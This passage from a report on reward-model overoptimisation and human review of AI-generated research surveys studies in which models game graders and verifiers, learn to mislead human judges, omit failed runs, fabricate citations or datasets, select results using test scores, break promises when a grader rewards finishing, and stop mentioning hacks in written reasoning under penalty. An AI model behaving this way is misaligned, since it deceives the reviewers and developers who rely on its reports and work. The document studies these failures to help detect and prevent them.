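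Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the judges and defined its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then optimised language models against these. The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

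- best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs: true score = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline in true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

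Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for example, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall by itself. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise with equal variance, and both are normally distributed, then an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Selecting for the score then raises quality by less than it raises the score, but it does not make outputs worse on average.

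They also found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it kept the model from moving as far but did not improve the true score at any given distance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) is more favourable to the penalty, reporting that training was stable with it and could overoptimise severely without it. The two findings are compatible, since stopping in time is valuable, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the 2025 paper's experiments without the penalty, a level of KL divergence that did not cause immediate collapse in models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters coincided with severe overoptimisation in one with 2.8 billion.

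Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use. Training beyond a KL divergence of about ln M risks overoptimisation, while stopping well short of it wastes some of the data.

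The experiments varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 and treated the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct. For the smallest reward model trained on those choices, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were strictly proportional to √ln M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Expert judgements are expensive, so a laboratory would soon find it hard to justify buying more of them.

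Both studies used a reward model in place of human judges. They measure how far a learned score departs from its source, but not the judges' own mistakes, which caused all the damage in the worked example.

### Using the reward model as a filter

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to select among its outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

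In the worked example, this method returns the wrong polished answer whenever it appears among the n samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for n = 1, 34% for n = 4, and 81% for n = 16. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model that learned from a 51% majority does as much harm as one that learned from a 90% majority. If the correct answer scored even slightly higher than the wrong one, the method would fail only when all n samples were wrong.

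A moderate n can therefore help a great deal when the reward model is usually right. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can be close to optimal if n is well chosen and the starting model gives good answers often enough, but that it gets worse once n is too large. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. With their alternative method, which discounts unusually high scores, accuracy levelled off but did not fall.

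They also prove a limit that applies to any method of selecting among a model's outputs. If the starting model produces the best answer with a probability of 1%, then in the worst case the selected answer falls short of it by at least 2.5 times the reward model's typical error. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the shortfall is at least 25 times that error. A new scientific result may well be an answer that the model rarely produces, and the guarantees are weakest for such answers.

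Best-of-n always returns something, even if every candidate is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable answers it returned more than doubled as n went from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let judges reject all the candidates and to fit

P(choose answer i) = exp(Rᵢ) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)],

where the 1 stands for rejecting everything. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, R has a meaningful zero: judges are more likely to accept than reject a single answer with a positive score. The system can then generate answers in small batches, stop when one is good enough, and otherwise return nothing. This cut unacceptable answers by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-n. The tests concerned the sentiment of film reviews, which is much easier to judge than science. SciArena's "both bad" votes are the kind of data this method needs.

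A positive score still means only that judges would probably accept the answer. Developers need gold labels to estimate the error rate. *I-CALM* (2026) describes how to set a threshold on a model's stated confidence so that, with high probability, the share of wrong answers among those accepted stays below a target. The same procedure works for a reward model's score. Developers label a sample of outputs, calculate an upper bound on the error rate above each possible threshold, and choose a threshold whose bound meets the target.

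Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the bounds must be stricter. With 20 thresholds and the simplest correction, developers need about 600 accepted outputs without an error, instead of 300, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The guarantee also assumes that later outputs resemble the labelled ones, and *Conformal Thinking* (2026) warns that it can fail when they don't. Training the model on the same score would make its outputs differ from the labelled ones, so developers should set the threshold again with fresh labels after each round of training.

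### Rewards that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the mathematics of training stays the same. If a checker in the worked example gives 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, training at β = 0.1 leaves the model wrong about once in 200,000 answers.

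*DeepSeek-R1* describes a model trained with automatic checks on its answers. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, software compiled the code and ran it on test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. During training, the first version's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

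DeepSeek used a learned reward for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. This reward was learned from another AI model's judgements of 66,000 pairs of responses. The final stage, which also included checkable tasks, raised scores on two tests of user preference by 25 and 17 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 points on the AIME and 0.3 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, although earlier stages had trained the model heavily on reasoning.

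Reinforcement learning has since grown to use more computing power, on balance, than the initial training on text, according to Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026). Developers are also extending it to scientific work. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on research tasks written by physicists.

Models can also learn to exploit gaps in automatic checkers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models labelled examples and asked for the general rule behind them. When the checker tested only whether the output gave the right label for each example, models learned to list the labels instead of stating the rule. A stricter check that used structurally equivalent versions of the task removed the incentive to do this. A scientific model trained with the weaker check could learn to fit a dataset without finding the mechanism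 that produced it.

A checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards a correct number reached by invalid reasoning, as *Wrong the Same Way* notes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checker with deliberately awkward inputs before training begins. Once training is under way, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves limits on what the checker's verdicts can reveal about its mistakes. The correction that paper proposes requires someone to check whether a sample of responses is actually correct.

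### What is left for human judgement

No program can decide whether an experiment is worth running, or whether an interpretation goes further than the data allow. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use an AI judge with a rubric for such open-ended tasks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which concerns financial services, gives the practical reason: experts have too little time to judge outputs at the scale reinforcement learning requires, but they can write a limited set of criteria.

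*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate a reward from a rubric. An answer earns the weight of each desirable feature it has and each undesirable feature it avoids, and its reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. If a rubric gives 3 points for the right mechanism, 1 for clarity, 1 for citing evidence, and 2 for not overstating the conclusion, an answer with the wrong mechanism can still earn 4 of the 7 points. Experts who want to prevent this must give correctness more weight or make it a condition for any reward.

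The AI judge must also be able to recognise a wrong mechanism. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on the verdicts of an AI judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. The models had to answer school mathematics problems without working through them, which kept accuracy unusually low. Zhou also shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest on questions that models usually get wrong.

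## Testing whether training made answers more correct or only more convincing

The mathematics problems had known answers, so Zhou could show that the models had fooled the AI judge. A developer who tracks only approval cannot tell whether approval rose because the answers got better or because the wrong answers got more persuasive. To tell these apart, the developer needs gold labels that mark which answers are correct, human judgements of the same outputs, and a copy of the model from before training.

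The test has four steps:

1. Choose requests that training did not use and that have gold labels.
2. Have the starting model and the trained model answer each request, and calculate what share of each model's answers is correct.
3. Have people judge the same answers, with the time and materials that real reviewers would have. Hide which model wrote each answer, and never show a judge the same request twice.
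4. Calculate each model's false approval rate from its wrong answers.

Training has improved the answers if correctness rises and false approval, the share of wrong answers that judges approve, stays about the same. It has only made them more convincing if correctness stays flat while false approval rises. Both can also rise. Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and judges approve 30% of these, so 12 wrong answers reach users. If the trained model gets only 30 wrong but judges approve half of them, 15 wrong answers reach users, more than before even though the model has improved.

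False approval can also rise because training has fixed the easy mistakes, leaving errors mostly on hard questions, where judges would have done badly anyway. To allow for this, developers should compare false approval only on requests that both models got wrong.

### Judges approved more wrong answers after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with 150 hours of human study. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had supplied the gold labels. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's test cases, which averaged 34 per problem.

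The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers to such questions and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest test cases. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Human verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

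The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. These are the results for 250 questions per task:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
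| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, while false approval rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each comparison probably includes about 100 such questions, which would give a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

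The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The effect also wasn't limited to a few gullible judges, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model's output.

The written comments show that both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The starting model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model produced consistent arguments with plausible statistics.

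The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of test cases, while the starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Judges easily found the error in the starting model's program because the code was clearly organised. The trained model's program had complex nested loops, so judges relied on their own tests, and the program passed them all. An AI-written data analysis could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it works on the few cases the reviewer tries but fails on others.

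Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels. Correctness rose, and false approval increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the earlier results came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. A detector's success at catching planted deception is therefore poor evidence that it will catch misleading outputs that arise by accident.

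### The reward model never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code behind the reading experiments. The reward models scored answers and arguments without access to the relevant story. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, on average less than a tenth of its length. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 87% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

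In most cases, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so training could do little except make the model's arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the setup that used the general reward. They gave both the reward model and the model in training the whole story, which required a newer language model that could process longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

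It isn't entirely clear which repair made the difference. When the researchers removed the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, which means the newer model or the new instructions must have contributed too.

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study or measure false approval. The repaired model made fewer errors, but those that remained could have become harder to catch. In the programming task, they found that the training code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect in that task.

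Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately made the reward models flawed to imitate real supervision. People under time pressure cannot check a long article for every answer either. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The reply is partly convincing, because a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read and a judge with three minutes would miss most of it. But the judge could still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply is a weaker defence of shortening the story for the model in training, since a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to withhold the text those answers depend on.

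The finding that people approved far more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. But the reading experiments no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when both the model and the reward model have the relevant text. The programming result is better evidence because two simple tests realistically imitate a hurried reviewer, but the experiment needs to be repeated with complete problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they note that production systems trained on users' feedback have learned to mislead people.

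In scientific work, reward models, like human judges, need access to the cited papers and to the data and code behind any analysis.

### Evidence that judges never see

Judges may never see some of the evidence. Suppose an AI system tries 20 versions of a data analysis and reports only the one that found an effect. If no real effect exists, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will still find one 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one finds an effect is 64%. A judge who reads about only the successful test will trust it far too much, and spending more time on the report won't help because it omits the other 19.

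Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this situation mathematically in 2024, under the name of partial observability. Let s be everything the AI system did, o the part that the judge sees, and G(s) the true value of the work. The judge considers what could have led to o, gives each possibility s′ a probability B(s′ | o), and rates the work by its average value:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), where the sum runs over all s′.

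With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent value, G_obs, instead of the true value, G. Training therefore favours work that looks valuable to someone who sees only o.

The judge overestimates some work and underestimates other work. Let E₊ be the average amount of overestimation across everything a model does, counting zero where there is none, and let E₋ be the average amount of underestimation. Then

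average apparent value − average true value = E₊ − E₋.

Switching from a model with the highest possible true value to one with the highest possible apparent value raises apparent value, lowers true value, or does both, unless each model is best by both standards. This increases the left side of the equation, so E₊ rises, E₋ falls, or both.

For example, suppose a system runs 20 analyses and only one succeeds. If it reports all 20, the report has a true value of 6, and the judge, who can see everything, also rates it 6. If it reports only the successful analysis, the true value is 2 but the judge rates it 9. RLHF therefore favours the selective report by 3 points, although its true value is 4 points lower, and the judge's overestimate rises from 0 to 7.

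Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It can arise without intent to deceive, because training selects whatever gets the higher rating. They also describe overjustification, in which a system gives up some true value to make its good work more visible. For example, a system might spend so long documenting routine checks for the judge that it skips a useful one. The documentation reduces how much the judge underestimates the work, but skipping the check makes the work worse.

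The same result applies to answers that are either right or wrong. E₊ is then the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and E₋ is the share that are correct but rejected. If training for approval leaves correctness unchanged, the theory predicts that false approval will rise, false rejection will fall, or both. Wen and colleagues found that false approval rose.

The theorem assumes that judges understand everything they see and apply consistent standards, so collecting more judgements or hiring better experts cannot solve the problem. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knew exactly what the judges saw and believed could sometimes infer the true values. In other cases, different true values would lead to the same choices, and the developer could not tell them apart with any amount of preference data.

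It is easier to show the judges more. Laboratory software can record every run automatically, including the failures, and attach the log to the output. The AI system shouldn't write or edit this log, or it could leave out the same runs again.

### Later training stages sided with the grader

A complete log of what a model did doesn't show what would have changed its behaviour. One model may learn to give correct answers while another learns to satisfy the grader, the process that scores its outputs. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards correct answers, but they can behave very differently once the grader makes mistakes or is absent.

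Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preferences in a request doesn't measure this well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

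Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

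They applied the method to early and late stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later stage | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

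At both stages, the model broke more promises in the first column than in the second, and the difference was much larger at the later stage. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken fewer in the first column.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. Its choices between the preferences of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time.

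The evidence comes from a single training run of an older model, and all the tasks involved programming. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. At the earlier stage, both copies broke fewer promises than the unaltered model, so the invented documents may have had side effects. The researchers suspect that the documents drew the model's attention to honesty in general.

More recent evidence is mixed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat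 on complex tasks. This is encouraging, although a reward-seeking model would also cheat less if it expected the grader to notice.

If a scientific model gives accurate answers mainly when there are signs that someone will check them, a before-and-after test that looks like an examination will overstate its accuracy in ordinary use. Developers should therefore include requests that closely resemble real work and check those answers afterwards.

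### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is optimizing for the grader instead of the task. This method misses some cases. In tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 from two stages of training reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. OpenAI has also reported that reasoning about feedback and oversight increased during training, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what models write.

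Training on the written reasoning can make it less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

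- Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common.
- Words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working. If we treat the 26% as the increase in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start of training became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46.

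Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. One comparison in a small run doesn't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) After such accidents, developers may miss bad behaviour or wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Later models that learn from the affected reasoning could inherit the problem. However, Redwood Research notes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning to argue that its models were safe.

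A model's reasoning can also become misleading even when training does not penalize shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when researchers added a KL penalty to the training of open models, the models learned to hack while claiming in their reasoning to solve the problem properly. Written reasoning is still worth reading, but developers should count shortcuts from the model's actions and outputs. For a data analysis, this means comparing the code and the log of runs with the method described in the text.

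### Warning signs during training

The following changes should prompt a developer to look more closely before training continues:

| What the developer sees | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges approve more answers, but no more of them are correct | Answers have become more persuasive | False approval on requests that both versions got wrong |
| Judges become more confident in wrong answers | The model produces better-looking evidence | Whether the quotations, figures and citations are real |
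| Code passes reviewers' tests but fails others | The model has learned what reviewers usually try | A larger set of tests, kept out of training |
| The model nearly always picks the same option | It lacks the information it needs | Whether it and the reward model receive the full material |
| Reports contain fewer failed runs | The work has improved, or the model omits failures | The automatic log of all runs |
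| The reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts | The model takes fewer, or mentions fewer | Shortcuts counted from code and actions |
| Accuracy is lower in ordinary use than in tests | The model behaves differently when it expects a grader, or the real requests are harder | Matched requests with and without signs of a test |

Detecting small changes in the rate of false approval takes many hours of review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 360 wrong answers from each version of the model. At ten minutes per answer, judging both sets takes about 120 hours. The judges must also see correct answers, since otherwise they could soon learn to reject everything. Adding an equal number of correct answers brings the total to about 240 hours.

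## Setting up a review stage: what reviewers see, when, and what they sign for

A laboratory or journal that uses a finished model usually can't change how its developer trained it, but it can decide how people check the output. It has to choose what reviewers judge at one time, which materials they get, when work pauses for their review, whether they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and how much of the output they review.

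### Claim, analysis or paper

A single verdict on a whole paper, like a vote on a whole answer, doesn't show which part is wrong. The statistics may be sound while the interpretation is mistaken, as often happened in the Kosmos reports.

Reviewing claim by claim solves this problem. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a writing system that separates claims based on the literature from claims based on the project's own results. A reviewer can check the first kind against the cited paper and the second against the code and data that produced the result.

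However, some faults don't show up in any single claim. If a system ran 20 analyses and reported one, every number in the report may match that analysis's output. A correct result can also rest on bad reasoning. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), AI agents tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in simulated physics data. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, they reached results that looked right through reasoning that fails when conditions change. A reviewer who judged only the final claim could have accepted all eight.

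For most empirical work, a single analysis is therefore a sensible unit of review. It includes one question, the data, the code, every run, and the claims that depend on them. A paper with four analyses gets four verdicts, plus a fifth on whether the conclusions follow. At the earlier estimate of two hours to repeat an analysis, the first four verdicts take about a working day.

### What the reviewer gets to see

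Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They invented a research task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. In the task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, and the system must develop a method that predicts whether a sequence will be accepted.

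Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for four flaws. The table includes some details from their study's 2025 preprint, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*.

| Possible flaw | How the researchers tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks (standard test datasets) | The system chose 4 of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see earlier best scores, and 18% when it could not. |
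| Data leakage (using test data during training) | Wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the test data limited honest accuracy to about 80% or 70% | No clear leakage, but both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or invented new data, without disclosing it |
| Misusing metrics | The system could report either or both of two equally valid measures of accuracy | No clear sign of deliberate misuse, but the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected the choice |
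| Selecting results after seeing the test scores | The researchers reversed the test scores of five candidate results and left their other scores alone | Agent Laboratory's preference for the candidate with the best training and validation scores fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst ones 49% of the time, up from 0%. |

The last flaw matters because test data give a fair estimate of accuracy only if they play no part in choosing among candidate results. In both systems, the component that ranked the candidates had access to the test scores.

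Someone who reads only the paper would find the undisclosed datasets especially hard to notice. In three of 20 runs in the leakage test, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy, although no method could be expected to exceed 80% on the data supplied. The system had used a smaller or invented dataset and sometimes left this out of its papers.

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an auditor could detect such problems. They assembled equal numbers of flawed and clean projects, and added undisclosed changes to the data as a fifth category. Given only the paper and the task description, the auditor classified 53.7% of projects correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 81.5% correctly.

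The auditor in the preprint was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from detection rules written for each flaw. The researchers had also planted all the examples of leakage and metric misuse by altering code, results or logs, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The 81.5% is therefore not an estimate of what human reviewers would catch. But the low score without logs probably applies to people too, because a human reader of the paper lacks the same information.

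Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper an automated system produces. *Paper Pilot* adds the code version, random seeds, software settings, and digital fingerprints of the data files. With these, a reviewer can confirm that the files under review are the ones that produced the results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* similarly advises basing checks on raw data and logs instead of the model's interpretation of them.

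The most useful finding in a review is sometimes that something is missing. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on a submission to a conference for AI-written research notes that the paper described a calibration step, but the code contained neither the data nor the program for it. The report concluded that the code was unlikely to reproduce the results.

A reviewer who receives thousands of lines of logs may not read them. Ordinary software could generate a one-page index from the log, listing every run, the dataset and number of rows used, the result, and whether the result appears in the paper. The reviewer could then spot an undisclosed change of dataset in a minute or two.

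### Where the work stops for a person

A gate is a point where work can't continue until a person approves it. Early gates can stop a weak idea before it leads to an invalid method, unreliable results and a well-written paper.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), which writes social science papers from existing datasets. HLER has three gates, where a person selects the research question, reviews the method for separating cause from correlation, and decides whether to publish. The language model is restricted to reasoning and writing, while fixed code prepares the data and calculates the estimates.

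The comparison system used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions for the shared reasoning steps. But it had no gates, and the model wrote its own code for preparing and analysing data.

The experiment had 280 runs. In the main part, each system ran 25 times on each of four datasets: UK Biobank, two Chinese health surveys, and household registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning. Three experts judged every run without being told which system had produced it. They found critical failures in 72% of the unrestricted system's 100 runs and 16% of HLER's.

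Fabrications, mostly of references, were the main problem in 21 of the unrestricted runs and 3 of HLER's. Overall failure rates differed most on the Qing registers (88% against 16%), which are also the data a language model is least likely to know. Each system had only 25 runs per dataset, so this pattern is at most suggestive.

The fall from 72% to 16% combines the effect of the gates with the effect of the fixed code. In the other 80 runs, on the two Chinese health surveys, Zhu and colleagues switched each feature on and off separately. These are the failure rates, with 20 runs in each cell:

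| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The gates lowered the failure rate by an average of 20 points (15 when the code was fixed and 25 when the model wrote it). Fixing the code lowered it by an average of 30 points (25 with gates and 35 without). In this experiment, restricting the model helped somewhat more than adding people. The margin of error on each average is about 21 points, which is just wide enough that the gates may have had no effect.

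It also isn't clear how the fixed code helped, since errors in data processing were the main problem in only one of the 72 failed runs in which the model wrote the code. The people at the gates may not account for all of the gates' effect, because HLER also had AI approval agents there, which the unrestricted system lacked.

The 16% figure also depends on how Zhu and colleagues counted failures. They counted a run as a success if the person at the last gate found a flaw and refused to publish, which is reasonable because the gate is there to stop bad papers. The experts found the causal method unconvincing in 35% of HLER's 100 runs, about half the unrestricted system's 69%. At least 19 of HLER's runs therefore had a weak method but didn't count as failures, presumably because a person kept the papers from being published.

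To judge the gates properly, we would also need the gatekeepers' false rejection rate, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. They also didn't measure how long the gatekeepers took or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

More approval gates aren't necessarily better, because a person who must approve something every few minutes may well stop reading carefully. *Paper Pilot* has eight gates, covering the scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, overruling of AI reviewers, individual sections, and final release. In its main test, models invented up to 25% of their citations without the system's citation rules, and none with them. That test covered rules imposed on the model, so it doesn't show whether eight human approvals work better than three.

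*Paper Pilot* has written conditions at each gate under which the work may not pass, and this seems worth copying. Without them, the reviewer has to decide what counts as a serious problem while looking at a polished draft that makes the problem look minor.

### Committing before the results are known

HLER's gatekeeper selects the question before seeing any estimates and approves the method before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive result can't lead the gatekeeper to accept a weak method. Some journals do something similar with Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and method first and the journal agrees to publish whatever the results.

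Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, propose extending this to AI research. Reviewers would approve the question, method and planned evidence before anyone knows the results. AI tools would later check whether the paper followed the plan, and people would decide whether any departures were justified. Theoretical and exploratory work would need other terms, such as a list of statements to prove.

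AI makes this kind of commitment easier to fake. An HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about $0.80 to $1.50, so someone could try 20 plans for at most $30 and submit the one that worked. A laboratory can prevent this by withholding the outcome data until reviewers have approved the plan. A journal usually can't, but it can ask for an automatic log that shows when the system first opened the data.

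Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to counter automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. For a data analysis, a reviewer would first receive only the question, a description of the data, and the plan, and would write down roughly what result they expect and which findings would make the analysis unusable before opening the report.

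HLER doesn't test whether it helps reviewers to write down what they expect first, because its gatekeepers see what the AI proposes before they decide. Writing down an expectation takes only a few minutes, so it is worth trying even without strong evidence that it reduces errors. Repeating the whole analysis independently is a stronger form of commitment, but it takes hours, so a laboratory may want to keep it for results that much other work depends on.

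### Everything, a random sample, or flagged items

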